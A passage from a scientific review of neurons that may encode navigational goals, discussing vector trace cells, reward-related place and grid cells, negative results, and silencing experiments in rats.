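Poulter, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Trace cells in the Subiculum of the Hippocampal formation*, recorded from rats foraging in a box before a new cue was added, while it was present, and after it was removed. The cue was a small object or an extended barrier. They studied 253 neurons that gained a firing field at a particular distance and allocentric direction from the cue. After the cue was removed, 73 of these (29 per cent), which they call vector trace cells, kept firing in the same region. To qualify, a cell had to exceed the 90th percentile of shuffled data on two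 measures: how strongly it fired in the old field, and how much the old and new fields overlapped. Chance could account for at most 25 of the 73.

An object might leave a smell behind, so the experimenters rotated either the box and its floor or the cues in the surrounding room. In all 13 cells they tested, the field stayed aligned with the room. A field that depended on an odour on the floor would have rotated with the box.

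The traces weakened over time. After two and a half hours they were still stronger than in other cells, but the difference was only just significant (P = 0.042). The direction stayed about the same, while the average distance grew from 19 centimetres with the cue present to 26 without it, so the cells fired as if the cue had been farther away than it was. Poulter and colleagues connect this to people's tendency to overestimate short distances from memory.

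The traces probably have more to do with updating the cognitive map than with navigation. Lever (2026), in *(Remembering) Vector Coding of Boundaries and Objects in the Subiculum*, treats the cells as boundary vector cells, which fire at a set distance and direction from a wall, with a memory added. Wang and Bicanski (2026), in *Dynamic Updating of Cognitive Maps via Traces of Experience in the Subiculum*, modelled how the memory might arise. Their simulated neurons receive one input from perception and another from CA1 place cells, which carry the animal's memory of the place. When an object disappears, the two inputs no longer match, and the mismatch gradually changes the connections from CA1. The model does not include a goal. With a range of learning rates, it reproduced most of the recorded findings, including how many cells kept a trace of each kind of cue.

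The bat neurons that lost their tuning to the hidden platform did so within minutes of its move, which counts against a long-lasting trace of the kind found in the subiculum. The neurons could still reflect a memory for objects that updates as soon as the bat finds the platform somewhere else, because such a memory would drop the old position just as a goal code would.

### Egocentric bearing cells in people

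Kunz and colleagues recorded 729 neurons in 14 epilepsy patients who played a navigation game on a screen. The patients first learned where eight objects belonged in a virtual arena. In each later trial they saw one of the objects, steered to where they remembered it, and pressed a button. The object appeared in the arena only after they responded, so the goal had no object at it while they steered. The goal changed from trial to trial, but the arena stayed the same.

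As in the search for convergence sinks in rats, the researchers tested a grid of candidate points for every neuron and looked for a cluster of neighbouring points larger than shuffled data would produce. They found such a cluster for 90 neurons (12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent expected by chance) and named these neurons egocentric bearing cells. In the parahippocampal cortex, which borders the hippocampus, the share was 28 per cent. Thirty-two of the 90 were tuned to particular combinations of bearing and distance, which makes them vector cells in the strict sense.

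The reference points were scattered across the arena rather than located at the goals, with more near the centre than an even spread would give, much like the points that Jercog and colleagues found in mice with no goal. Only 2 of the 90 were significantly close to an object's location, when chance would give four or five. The result was the same using the places where patients wrongly remembered the objects.

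In a second game, 12 patients travelled to treasure chests on a virtual beach, and 74 of 737 neurons met the criteria. Between the tasks, the game carried each patient up to a viewing platform without any steering. The cells kept their tuning during the ride, which would be unlikely if they signalled the goal a person was steering towards.

These results show that egocentric bearing cells are not tuned to fixed goal locations. They are weaker evidence about whether the cells track the current goal, because the search assumed that each cell's reference point stayed fixed for the whole session. If a neuron always fired when the current goal was straight ahead, its reference point would have moved among eight places, and the search would probably have missed it. The search might even have classified the neuron as tuned to the arena's centre, because the average goal lies inwards from most positions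 near the edge. Fitting each neuron's firing in the same recordings to the bearing of the object named on each trial would show whether it tracks the current goal.

### A target that the rat chases

The closest comparison to testing an item with and without its value comes from the retrosplenial cortex, an area involved in converting between egocentric and allocentric directions. Saldanha, Bjerke and colleagues (2026), in *Active pursuit gates egocentric coding in Retrosplenial Cortex*, recorded there while rats chased a moving bait. Some neurons encoded the bait's location relative to the rat's head, but only during chases. These neurons were functionally distinct from those that encoded walls or stationary objects. During pursuit they became less sensitive to allocentric head direction and more sensitive to egocentric variables, while neurons tuned to the walls kept the same tuning throughout.

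An entorhinal-type object code would not behave like this, since it should treat a bait as one more object. But unlike a stationary tower, a chased bait moves and the rat wants it. The rat also runs faster during pursuit and keeps its eyes and whiskers on the target. Moving a bait past a rat too well fed to chase it would show which of these differences matters.

### Which cells have earned the name

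The table sets the main results against the four manipulations.

| Cells | Object without value | Goal without an object | Object removed or moved | Goal switched, objects unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-vector cells, mouse | Fire | No goal in the task | Field moves with the object | No goal in the task |
| Vector trace cells, rat | Fire | No goal in the task | Keep firing for hours | No goal in the task |
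| Egocentric bearing cells, human | Not tested | Reference points rarely near the goals | Objects out of sight during travel | Goal changed between trials, but analysis assumed fixed points |
| Goal-direction cells, bat | Not tested | Platform always present | 63% lose tuning to the old place | Not tested |
| Cells with convergence sinks, rat | No objects in the task | Sinks cluster near the goal | No objects in the task | Sinks move towards the new goal |

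On this evidence, the rat cells are the strongest candidates for encoding a goal rather than an object. No object marked the goal on the honeycomb maze, and the maze looked the same after Ormond and O'Keefe switched the goal. It is not obvious how cells that encode objects could produce sinks that gather near one unmarked platform and then move towards another. The evidence is stronger for the population than for single cells, most of which had sinks away from the goal.

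"Goal-direction cell" is a reasonable name for the bat neurons, but it is not yet proven that they are tuned to the goal rather than to the platform. An experimenter could test this by putting two identical platforms in the room, offering banana on only one, and switching the banana to the other halfway through. Neurons tuned to the goal would shift their tuning to the newly rewarded platform, while neurons tuned to a platform would not. The experimenter would have to deliver the banana only after the bat had landed, so that the smell could not reveal which platform was rewarded.

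Even a neuron whose tuning followed the food might not be tuned to goals as such. In the tunnel experiments, CA1 neurons were tuned to the distance of another bat, mostly when the two bats were on a collision course. Perhaps these neurons represent whatever matters most at the moment, which is usually a destination but can also be a possible collision. To distinguish this from a goal code, an experiment would need to make a flying bat keep track of an obstacle and a landing site in different directions at the same time.

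## Cells that mark the goal's own location, and recordings that find no goal signal

The candidate goal cells in bats and rats fire while the animal is still some way from its goal. Neurons could also mark a goal by firing more when the animal is there. More place cells could have their fields at the goal, or the same cells could fire faster there. Neuroscientists call this over-representation. Place fields otherwise cover an open floor fairly evenly, so an excess at the goal would distinguish it from other locations.

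### Place fields that gather at a goal

In 2001 the Mosers' laboratory recorded CA1 cells while rats swam round a ring-shaped water maze. A hidden platform rose within reach only after the rat had swum at least one lap. On every fourth trial the platform stayed out of reach, 22 centimetres below the surface, for the first minute. The researchers analysed only those minutes, when the rat could not see or touch anything that marked the goal's location.

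The researchers recorded 80 cells from nine rats whose platform was always in the same position. If the cells' firing peaks had been spread evenly around the ring, six or seven would have fallen in each of twelve equal segments. The platform's segment had 19, and the others had between three and nine each. In four rats whose platform changed position from trial to trial, no segment had an excess of peaks. The rats slowed down over the platform, but slow swimming elsewhere in the ring did not raise the cells' firing. The segment just before the platform also had more peaks than the one just after it, which fits the idea that the cells signalled what the rat expected to find.

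### Cells that move with a reward

An excess of fields at a goal could come from ordinary place cells clustering there, or from cells that respond to the reward wherever it is. Moving the reward can distinguish the two. Gauthier and Tank (2018), in *A dedicated population for reward coding in the hippocampus*, did this with mice that ran along a virtual corridor while a microscope recorded the activity of thousands of cells in CA1 and the subiculum. In alternating blocks of trials, the mice got water either 366 or 166 centimetres from the start.

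Of 3,842 cells with a field in both conditions, most either kept their field in the same place or moved it to an apparently random one. About 4 per cent, some 160 cells, or 0.8 per cent of all the cells recorded, fired close to the reward in both conditions. A third of these 160 fired before the mouse reached either reward, so they could not have been responding to the water.

Gauthier and Tank then moved other mice back and forth between two corridors with different walls. Most place cells changed their fields at random, but the cells that made up the excess of fields near the reward in one corridor were also active near the reward in the other. Gauthier and Tank's best estimate was that all of the cells in this excess were active near both rewards. They concluded that the hippocampus has a small, dedicated population of reward cells.

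Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, found a much broader effect. They recorded CA1 cells in 11 mice that ran along a virtual track 450 centimetres long and licked for sugar water in an unmarked zone of 50 centimetres. Every few days the zone moved. A cell whose firing depends on position relative to the reward should then shift its field by the same amount. If the zone's start moves from $r$ to $r'$, a field at $p$ should move to

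$$p' = (p - r + r') \bmod 450$$

where the remainder after division by 450 appears because the mouse returns to the start after each lap. Suppose the zone moves from 80 to 320 centimetres. A field at 30 centimetres, which is 50 before the reward, should move to 270. A field at 400 centimetres should wrap round to 190.

On the first day that the reward moved, 1,082 cells changed their fields, and 453 of them (42 per cent) had new fields within 50 centimetres of the predicted position. On the last day that it moved, the share was 56 per cent. If the fields had moved to uniformly random positions, about 22 per cent would have been that close. After applying further criteria, Sosa and colleagues classed 16 per cent of place cells as "reward-relative". Many of these had fields more than 50 centimetres from the reward, so an analysis limited to cells near the reward would have missed them.

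Mice slow down and lick as they approach a reward, so their position relative to the reward is correlated with their movement. Sosa and colleagues fitted a statistical model that included both. Among the reward-relative cells that the model fitted well, position relative to the reward was the best predictor for 33 per cent and running speed for 21 per cent. If cells are classed as reward-relative only when position relative to the reward is their best or second-best predictor, their share of place cells falls from 16 to about 9 per cent. Movement alone still seems unlikely to explain the firing, which often changed several trials before the mice changed where they licked.

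These results do not support a fixed class of reward cells. The reward-relative group grew with experience, recruiting cells that had previously been place cells or had had no field. The difference may partly depend on where in the hippocampus the recordings were made. *Different encoding of reward location in dorsal and intermediate hippocampus* reports that in mice that learned several reward locations, the same cells in intermediate CA1 fired ahead of each one, while in dorsal CA1 the active cells changed with the location.

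Both kinds of cell seem to depend on the animal expecting a reward. In *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps* (Krishnan, Heer and colleagues, 2022), mice learned that the reward would no longer come, and the excess of place fields near its location vanished, although the mice stayed engaged with the task.

### Grid cells near remembered rewards

Two papers in the same issue of *Science* extended the effect to the entorhinal cortex, where the regular lattice of grid-cell firing had seemed to provide a neutral measure of space. In *The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals*, Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019) trained rats to find three food pellets hidden in a round board with 177 wells, and changed the baited wells every day. They compared grid fields in unrewarded sessions before and after learning and found that many had moved towards the baited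 wells.

Boccara and colleagues analysed 56 grid cells from four rats. They paired each field with the nearest one from the later session, up to 20 centimetres away. The fields were about 35 centimetres apart, and in a triangular lattice with that spacing every point is within about 20 centimetres of a field. Nearly every field would therefore have had a partner even if the grid had shifted at random, so the evidence is the direction of the shifts. The rats also spent more time near the wells after learning. To allow for this, the researchers drew equal amounts of data from both sessions for each part of the board, and used a model fitted to the first session to predict what the rats' later behaviour alone would have produced.

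According to Medical Xpress' *Grid cells create 'treasure map' in rat brain* (2019), place cells also shifted their firing towards the rewards, but they had reset by the next day, whereas the grid cells' firing pattern stayed deformed overnight.

Butler, Hardcastle and Giocomo (2019), in *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps*, recorded entorhinal neurons in rats that either foraged freely or had to return to a remembered place for a reward. The spatial maps changed between the tasks, and a decoder could estimate the rat's position more accurately near the remembered reward.

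### What an animal can learn from these cells at a distance

When a rat is one metre from a goal and outside the fields of the many place cells clustered there, those cells are mostly silent, and equally so whether the goal is to the north or to the south. Once the rat arrives, the extra cells could let it recognise the place and estimate its position more precisely. If the errors of different cells are independent, four times as many cells halve the error in that estimate.

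Reward-relative cells work at a greater range. In Sosa and colleagues' mice, a decoder could estimate position relative to the reward from about 1 metre before the start of the zone to 1.5 metres after it. On a track, a mouse needs only this information to reach the reward, since it can only run forwards. On an open floor, a cell that fires one metre from the reward would fire anywhere on a circle more than six metres around, so its firing would not indicate which way to go.

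A rat could still find the goal by moving and noticing how the distance changes. If it starts 100 centimetres away, a 10-centimetre step leaves it 90 centimetres from the goal if the step is straight towards it, 100.5 if at right angles and 110 if directly away. From the change, the rat can tell how far off course the step was but not to which side, so it needs a second step in another direction. A goal-direction cell would make these trial steps unnecessary.

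Displaced grid fields are even less helpful. If a field has moved 10 centimetres towards the goal, the rat would need to know the field's original position to infer the goal's direction from the shift.

Cells that mark a goal's location could help guide navigation to it if they become active while the animal is elsewhere, as happens in replay that ends at a remembered well. But such replay does not require extra place fields at the well. Pfeiffer found that the home well became prominent in the activity during rats' ripples without place fields accumulating around it.

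### An unmarked zone with no excess

LaChance and colleagues report the most thorough negative result, in which the cells' reference points did not cluster at the goal. Four rats did the same task for weeks or months in a black box 120 centimetres square, with one white card on the south wall. When a rat entered an unmarked zone 15 centimetres square in the north-west part of the floor, a dispenser three metres overhead scattered one to four sugar pellets at random over the floor. The rat ate the pellets and then returned to the zone, about once a minute.

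The rats clearly knew the place. They visited it far more often than the three matching zones in the other quarters of the box, and they approached it about equally from every direction. The food was almost never in the zone, so the goal was separate from the place where the rats ate.

LaChance and colleagues recorded 415 neurons in the postrhinal cortex, an area with strong visual input that sends signals to the entorhinal cortex. In three of the rats, they then moved the electrodes deeper and recorded 286 neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex or the neighbouring parasubiculum. Many postrhinal neurons fire when the centre of the box is at a particular egocentric angle. The researchers tested 400 possible reference points for each neuron. The best points lay around the centre for 91 neurons without head-direction tuning, but were spread evenly over the floor for 128 neurons that also responded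 to head direction.

These 128 neurons were less sharply tuned to points in the goal zone than to points in the matching zones. The time the rats spent in the goal zone explains this. When a rat is 60 centimetres from a point, a sideways step of 5 centimetres changes the point's direction by about 5 degrees. When the rat is almost on top of the point, the same step can change the direction by 180 degrees. Time spent in the zone therefore adds angles that flatten tuning curves measured relative to points there.

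LaChance and colleagues corrected for this by occupancy matching. They divided the floor into 64 squares, each 15 centimetres wide, found the square the rat had visited least, and randomly sampled the same amount of data from every other square. After this correction, the deficit disappeared. However, the least-visited square limits how much of the recording can be used. If it had six seconds of data in a 20-minute session, the analysis would keep 384 of 1,200 seconds. Matching also equalises only the time spent in each square, not the rat's speed or heading there.

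No other measure showed a bias towards the goal, with or without matching. In 81 grid cells, 16 cells that fire along walls and 99 other spatially tuned neurons, neither field positions nor firing rates were biased towards the goal zone, and nor were the preferred directions of head-direction cells.

The zone covers 1/64 of the floor, so few grid fields would fall in it by chance. If each of the 81 grid cells had five fields in the box, the expected number would be about six, and a rise to eight or nine would be hard to detect. The comparison of firing rates uses more of the data. Together, the two measures rule out a large effect better than a small one.

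### Moving the white card

After finding no goal signal, LaChance and colleagues tested which surroundings the neurons were anchored to. Following a normal session, they moved the card to the east or west wall, or added an identical card on the north wall, but left the zone where it was. They always put the rat in at the south wall, facing north, to help it stay oriented.

When the card moved by 90 degrees, the preferred directions of the postrhinal neurons turned the same way, by an average of 51 degrees when the card moved in one direction and 63 when it moved in the other. LaChance and colleagues report that neither average differed statistically from 90, but their test only checks whether the shifts cluster near 90 rather than scatter at random. With 68 neurons and a standard deviation of 39 degrees, the standard error of the 51-degree average is about 5 degrees if the neurons are independent.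 The neurons therefore turned less than the card did, which suggests that something besides the card also influenced their preferred directions. With two cards, the neurons tended to fire for two opposite directions.

The entorhinal grid cells, wall cells and head-direction cells barely changed in any of these sessions. The electrodes always reached the entorhinal cortex later, when the rats had more practice. However, days of practice did not predict how far a neuron's preferred direction turned, and the change was abrupt at the border between the two areas.

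The rats mostly went to the correct zone. The exception came when the card was turned clockwise to the west wall, which would send a rat that relied on it to the north-east zone. The rats still entered the correct zone more often than the north-east one, but did not spend significantly more time there (P = 0.06). LaChance and colleagues suggest that the card, now close to the correct zone, got in the way. That would not explain why the north-east zone in particular gained, so the card probably had some influence on the rats' choices.

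The rats could reach their goal while the tuning of their postrhinal neurons was rotated relative to the room, so they were probably not relying on those neurons to remember where the goal was. The tuning of the entorhinal neurons stayed aligned with the room, but a correctly oriented map would do so whether or not it marked the goal.

### Why some recordings find an excess and others do not

Repeated routes are one likely cause of the excess at goals. Poucet and Hok (2017) point out in *Remembering goal locations* that rats in several positive studies repeatedly ran or swam the same path to the same goal, which might make place cells more excitable towards the end of the path. The ring-shaped maze allowed no other route, and LaChance and colleagues note that Boccara's rats shuttled along stereotyped paths between the three wells. Studies that made animals find new paths from many starting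 points have mostly found no excess.

Routes cannot be the whole explanation, because Butler and colleagues used a task similar to that of LaChance and colleagues, with one permanent goal zone, and found that grid cells and other spatial neurons fired faster near the zone. According to LaChance and colleagues, the main difference is that Butler and colleagues' rats got their reward in the zone. The extra firing may therefore have signalled an expected reward rather than the place as a destination.

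Waiting also seems to matter. In an older task similar to LaChance and colleagues', the rat had to stay in the unmarked zone for two seconds before a pellet fell somewhere else. Poucet and Hok report that place fields did not cluster at the zone, but that most place cells fired a few extra spikes there, outside their usual fields, peaking about one second into the wait. Capitano (2024), in *Local expansion of the grid cell map during a goal-directed navigation task*, reports that the grid became distorted around such a zone only when the rat had to stop in it. LaChance and colleagues' rats never had to stop, so a signal that depends on stopping would not have appeared in their recordings.

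Reward expectation does not fully explain why place fields gather at goals either. In *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals*, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2019) changed the value of two unmarked goal zones. The rats strongly preferred the more valuable zone, but their place cells did not respond to the difference in value, as they should have if fields gathered in proportion to the expected reward.

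Firing rates are already corrected for the time an animal spends in each place, but weak fields are easier to detect where it stays longer, so a careless analysis could find extra fields at a goal. This oversampling cannot easily explain Boccara and colleagues' result, which held after controlling for time spent in each place, or Gauthier and Tank's, in which the same cells fired near the reward after it had moved.

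The goal signal may also lie outside the cells that LaChance and colleagues examined. They did not record from CA1, where convergence sinks in rats cluster near a goal. Other laboratories have found neurons in the prefrontal cortex whose firing fields cluster at an unmarked goal. In rats that had to wait in an unmarked goal zone, some neurons in the retrosplenial cortex were tuned to the Euclidean distance to the zone.

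Some recordings may also miss a goal signal because it is too brief. Norwegian SciTech News' *The Brain's Searchlight* reports that in brief slices of time, the activity of grid cells also points towards the place the animal wants to reach. The Mosers' group pulled food across the floor on a fishing rod while a rat chased it, then compared the food's position with the position the grid cells represented, according to NTNU, their university. A map averaged over a session would hide this signal because it plots each spike where the rat was standing, so spikes fired during sweeps towards the goal from all over the floor end up scattered across the map.

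The simplest way to separate these explanations would be to run LaChance and colleagues' task with one change at a time. In some sessions the pellets would fall inside the zone, and in others the rat would have to wait there before they fell anywhere. If the same grid cells fired more at the zone only when the food was there, the 2019 findings would be about reward. If the cells fired more there whenever the rat had to wait, the findings would have more to do with stopping and expecting something to happen.

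## What silencing experiments in rats show

The recordings in bats and rats show that some neurons fire in relation to a goal, but not that the animal needs those neurons to reach it. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the neurons and see whether the animal still reaches the goal. Most recent experiments of this kind use optogenetics, in which researchers inject a virus that carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein. Neurons near the injection make the protein, and light from an implanted fibre then makes them fire or stops them from firing.

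If the animal makes mistakes while the light is on, it needs some of the activity in that brain area at that moment. The mistakes alone don't show which of the area's signals it needs, because the light affects every nearby cell that has the protein.

### A code for the next destination

In *The orbitofrontal cortex maps future navigational goals*, Basu, Gebauer and colleagues (2021) looked outside the hippocampus for neural activity that encodes an animal's goal. The orbitofrontal cortex lies at the front of the brain, above the eyes, and earlier work had linked it to choices based on past outcomes. Rats ran in near darkness along a straight track 2 metres long, with ten water wells 20 centimetres apart. Two wells at a time gave water. The rat had to alternate between them and lick for one to two seconds before water came. After at least six correct visits in a row, the experimenters switched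 to another pair.

Of 2,927 orbitofrontal neurons recorded in four rats, 81 per cent were tuned to position on the track, but most of these responded to a well mainly when it was the rat's destination. Their firing distinguished the wells clearly when the rat came to lick at them, and much less clearly when it ran over them on its way elsewhere.

To find out when the next goal appears in this activity, Basu and colleagues trained a decoder on the moments around departure and arrival, so that it would pick out patterns common to the start and end of a journey to a given well. They could decode the well where a rat was standing until 0.7 seconds before it set off. From 1.1 seconds before departure until the end of the journey, they could also decode the well it was going to visit. Unlike a theta sweep, the activity switched from one well to the other without representing the wells in between.

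The signal was weak at departure, when the decoder's accuracy was about four percentage points above the highest of five chance levels. These levels accounted for factors such as the rat's speed, running direction and length of journey. The signal strengthened over the next 2.5 seconds.

The orbitofrontal activity seems to identify the goal's location, not the vector to it. A pure vector code would be the same on arrival at every well, because the rat's distance from its goal is then zero. But the pattern on arrival differed between wells, and a similar pattern was already present at departure. In two other rats that ran up the stem of a T-shaped maze to a goal on the left or right, orbitofrontal activity distinguished the goals from 0.6 seconds before departure, although both routes began with the same stretch.

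Activity at departure matched the well the rat was about to visit as accurately on error trials as on correct trials, so the signal followed the rat's choice and not the correct well.

Basu and colleagues then suppressed orbitofrontal neurons in four rats with a drug that acts only on cells with an engineered receptor, and the rats chose wrong wells more often. In three other rats, they used about six light pulses a second to make the neurons fire at moments unrelated to the task, which disrupts an area's activity without silencing it.

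Errors rose as soon as 40 seconds of light pulses began, and declined gradually after the light went off. Six seconds of pulses caused more errors if they began as the rat set off than if they began as it started to lick, and the rats had mostly recovered by the next trial. In the Max Planck press release that Neuroscience News reprinted, Basu recalls that a rat that had been almost perfect walked past the correct well to a wrong one.

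The timing is the best evidence that the errors have to do with the goal signal. No rats received the light without the light-sensitive protein, but the same light in the same rats did less harm at another point in the task, so a side effect of the light is an unlikely explanation. The timing also fits the recorded activity. The researchers modelled how that activity changes from one moment to the next as

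$$x_t = x_{t-1} + x_{t-1}A$$

where $x_t$ is the list of firing rates at time $t$ and $A$ is a matrix that they fitted separately for each half-second. Starting from the activity at departure alone, the model reproduced the next 2.5 seconds well enough for them to decode the destination, including the wrong destination on error trials. If the activity at departure largely determines what follows, a disturbance at that moment should do the most damage.

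The experiment doesn't show what the rats lost. The pulses affected the whole area, and a rat that had forgotten which pair of wells was giving water would make the same errors as one that had lost its representation of the next goal.

The orbitofrontal cortex does not seem to depend on the hippocampus for its contribution. *The orbitofrontal cortex forms a context-generalized spatial schema that preserves topology* (2025), from the same laboratory, reports that the orbitofrontal map survived lesions of the hippocampus or the medial entorhinal cortex. The map also stayed the same when rats did the task in a different room or on a maze of a different shape, whereas the hippocampal and entorhinal maps changed almost completely.

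### One track, two sets of goals

The laboratory also recorded from the hippocampus while rats ran on a track of this kind. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues analysed 1,861 CA1 neurons from nine rats. On each trial the rat ran from one end of the track to the other and back, stopping at the same middle well in both directions. The middle well stayed the same for a block of 4 to 15 trials, changed for a second block, and changed back for a third. The rats therefore ran over the same places in the same directions while the set of rewarded wells changed.

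Most place cells kept their fields when the goals changed. Of the spatially tuned neurons, 59 per cent were stable across all three blocks, 9 per cent changed their fields when the goals changed, and the rest were unstable even between the two blocks with the same goals. A decoder trained on all three blocks estimated the rat's position with an average error of 12.6 centimetres, no worse than decoders trained on each block separately. But 40 per cent of the cells with stable fields changed their firing rates inside those fields when the middle goal moved.

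Golipour and colleagues used demixed principal component analysis to separate the effect of the goals from the effect of position. The firing rates of a thousand neurons at one moment can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the directions in which such points spread out most, but each direction usually mixes position with everything else that varies. The demixed version uses the experimenter's labels to average the activity over goals, which shows how it changes with position, and over positions, which shows how it changes with the goals. It then finds directions that capture each kind of change with as little of the other as possible.

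The table illustrates the idea with two invented neurons, A and B. It gives their firing rates in spikes per second at two places, with two different goals.

| Place and goal | A | B | A − B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West end, goal 1 | 15 | 7 | 8 | 22 |
| West end, goal 2 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| East end, goal 1 | 7 | 15 | −8 | 22 |
| East end, goal 2 | 5 | 13 | −8 | 18 |

Position and goal both affect each neuron's rate, so neither neuron alone separates them cleanly. But the difference between the two rates depends only on position, and their sum depends only on the goal. On a graph with the rates of A and B as its axes, the difference and the sum lie along perpendicular directions, so the goal can change without altering the estimate of position. In this example, the sum identifies the goal every time, even though the goal accounts for only 6 per cent of the variance and position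 for the other 94 per cent.

In the real recordings, the goal component accounted for 4.9 per cent of the variance, and the two largest position components together accounted for 40.1 per cent. The components were nearly at right angles, although the method does not force them to be. Activity along the goal axis distinguished the two sets of goals, while activity along the position axes hardly did.

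Golipour and colleagues call this signal a goal state. It indicates which set of wells currently gives water, but not which of them the rat will visit next or where that well is relative to the rat.

One of their comparisons is weaker than it looks. Along the goal axis, activity in the first block was farther from activity in the second block than from activity in the third, which had the same goals as the first (3.73 versus 1.91, in arbitrary units). But the researchers had defined the axis by contrasting the second block with the first and third combined, so noise alone would tend to produce a difference in that direction.

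Decoders tested on parts of the recordings not used for training give better evidence. From two seconds of CA1 activity, they identified the current set of goals with about 71 per cent accuracy, whether the rat was running or licking. As a control, the researchers split single blocks into three parts and treated the middle part as if it had different goals. The real goals were easier to decode than these false ones, so slow drift in the cells' activity does not explain the result.

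### Weakening the goal state

The nucleus reuniens, a small part of the thalamus, connects the medial prefrontal cortex with the hippocampus. Golipour and colleagues recorded from the nucleus reuniens and the medial prefrontal cortex, each in three rats. With equal numbers of neurons, they decoded the goal state about as well from either area as from the hippocampal area CA1, but they decoded position much less well.

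They could not decode from either area which well the rat would visit next. This counts somewhat against the medial prefrontal cortex as the source of the goal direction in Yu and colleagues' model, since that source would have to specify a particular destination. The area may matter more when an animal has to predict where its goal will be. Lee, Cho and Jo (2026), in *The medial prefrontal cortex is required for prospective navigation*, lesioned the area in rats learning a water maze whose platform moved around a circle by the same angle on every trial.

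Golipour and colleagues silenced the nucleus reuniens in four rats to test whether it contributes to the goal state in CA1. They used a protein that keeps suppressing firing after a brief flash of light, so a quarter-second blue pulse every five seconds was enough to silence the region for a whole session.

| Measure | Without light | With light | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable place cells whose rate changed with the goals | 39.1% | 29.6% | 0.020 |
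| Accuracy of decoding the goal state from 150 CA1 neurons | 72.8% | 65.6% | 0.015 |
| Error in decoding position from CA1 | 10.9 cm | 11.9 cm | 0.169 |
| Rats' accuracy in the task | 89.5% | 86.5% | 0.519 |

If 50 per cent is chance, the decoder lost about a third of its advantage over guessing, while the map of position stayed almost intact. The rapid place-cell sequences that run towards the middle well also weakened before the rats set off for it. All four rats had the light-sensitive protein, so there were none without it for comparison, and heat from the light might have contributed. However, the heat would have had to disturb the goal state while leaving the map of position almost intact.

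The rats did the task as well as before. The remaining goal signal may have been enough, or, more simply, the rats may not have needed the hippocampus at all. Golipour and colleagues report that rats with hippocampal lesions learn and perform normally on this maze under somewhat different task rules. The experiment therefore shows where part of the signal comes from but not what the rat uses it for. Golipour and colleagues propose that it helps with planning in more complex surroundings, but they did not test this.

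### One arena, two strategies

On a straight track, a rat only has to know which way to run and where to stop. In an open arena, it can reach a goal in more ways, and whether it needs CA1 seems to depend on which of them it has learned.

Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026), in *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, trained rats in a square arena 1.6 metres across, with a start box on each side and six sand-filled wells. Each day, the rat could dig up food in one well, a different one from the day before. It found this well in a few sample trials and had to return to it about 90 minutes later, when all six wells looked the same. Every well also held pellets that the rat could smell but not reach.

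For allocentric training, the experimenters started the day's trials from different boxes, so a rat had to know where the well was in the room and could not just repeat a route. For egocentric training, they started all of a day's trials from the same box, so a rat could solve the task by remembering a movement, such as running forward and bearing right. They also kept curtains closed around the arena for the first 18 egocentric sessions. From the nineteenth session on, the arena looked the same to both groups. After completing one kind of training, the rats rested for two weeks and then switched to the other.

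Gobbo and colleagues scored each choice trial with a performance index,

$$PI = 1 - \frac{k}{5}$$

where $k$ is the number of wrong wells the rat dug in before the right one. A rat that digs at random makes 2.5 errors on average and scores 0.5. In the first phase, both groups reached about 0.95.

The groups scored equally, so the researchers ran two further tests to check whether the rats in each group had solved the task differently. In the curtain test, they hid the arena's surroundings and removed the landmarks inside it. The allocentrically trained rats' score dropped to about chance, while the egocentrically trained rats' score did not change.

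In the 180-degree test, the experimenters moved both the starting position and the rewarded well half a turn around the arena's centre. Suppose a rat has learned to start in the middle of the west side and find food 120 centimetres ahead and 40 to its right. With the centre of the arena at (0, 0), it starts at (−80, 0) facing east, and the well is at (40, −40). After half a turn, the rat starts at (80, 0) facing west and the well is at (−40, 40), again 120 centimetres ahead and 40 to the right. The rat will find the food if it remembers the movement, but will go to the old well, 113 centimetres away, if it remembers the place. The egocentrically trained rats did as well as before.

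In the complementary test, the allocentrically trained rats could find the day's well from a start box they had not used in the sample trials.

Here, "allocentric" and "egocentric" describe what the rat remembers, not how its neurons are tuned. The cells Sarel and colleagues recorded in bats were tuned to egocentric goal direction, but a bat that approaches a hidden platform from different sides needs an allocentric memory of where the platform is in the room. A rat that repeats a movement from a fixed start does not need to know where its goal is. If goal-direction cells help animals navigate, they should matter more for the allocentric strategy.

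### Ten seconds in the start box

Gobbo and colleagues recorded CA1 neurons with a miniature microscope that detects the calcium entering active cells. They identified the cells active in the last 10 seconds before the rat left the start box and checked where in the arena each one usually fired. After both kinds of training, many of the cells had fields at one or more of the wells, up to 1.5 metres away. Most of these cells represented a single well after allocentric training, but they often represented two or more after egocentric training.

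That difference may not reflect planning. Place cells had more fields after egocentric training, and when a cell has fields at two wells, its firing could represent either one, wherever the rat is. A less precise map would therefore make activity in the start box less precise, regardless of how the rat made its choice.

The activity nevertheless tracked the rat's upcoming choice rather than the location of the reward, as in the orbitofrontal cortex. Cells that represented the correct well were more active before correct choices than before errors. Cells that represented the well the rat would visit first were active more often than expected by chance even before the day's first trial, when the rat could not know where the food was.

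The evidence that this relation depends on strategy is mixed. Cells that represented the first well to be visited became more prominent as departure approached in allocentrically trained rats but not in egocentrically trained rats. But the difference between correct and wrong choices was not significantly larger in one group than in the other (P = 0.129).

Many of the same cells were active before trips to a given well from different start boxes. The well's direction and distance differed between the boxes, so the cells represented the goal's place and not a goal vector. Calcium signals are too slow to show whether the cells fired in the rapid sequences that electrodes detect.

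### Switching off CA1 before departure

Gobbo and colleagues trained new rats for the silencing experiment. In some of them, CA1 neurons made a protein that stops them from firing under red light. In control rats, the neurons made only a fluorescent marker. In alternate sessions, the light was on while the rat was in the start box.

The light made allocentrically trained rats choose less accurately, but it had no detectable effect after egocentric training or in the control rats. The difference between the groups was significant (P < 0.001). Leaving the light on for the whole trial reduced accuracy a little more, but not significantly (P = 0.12). CA1 apparently made much of its contribution before the allocentrically trained rats set off.

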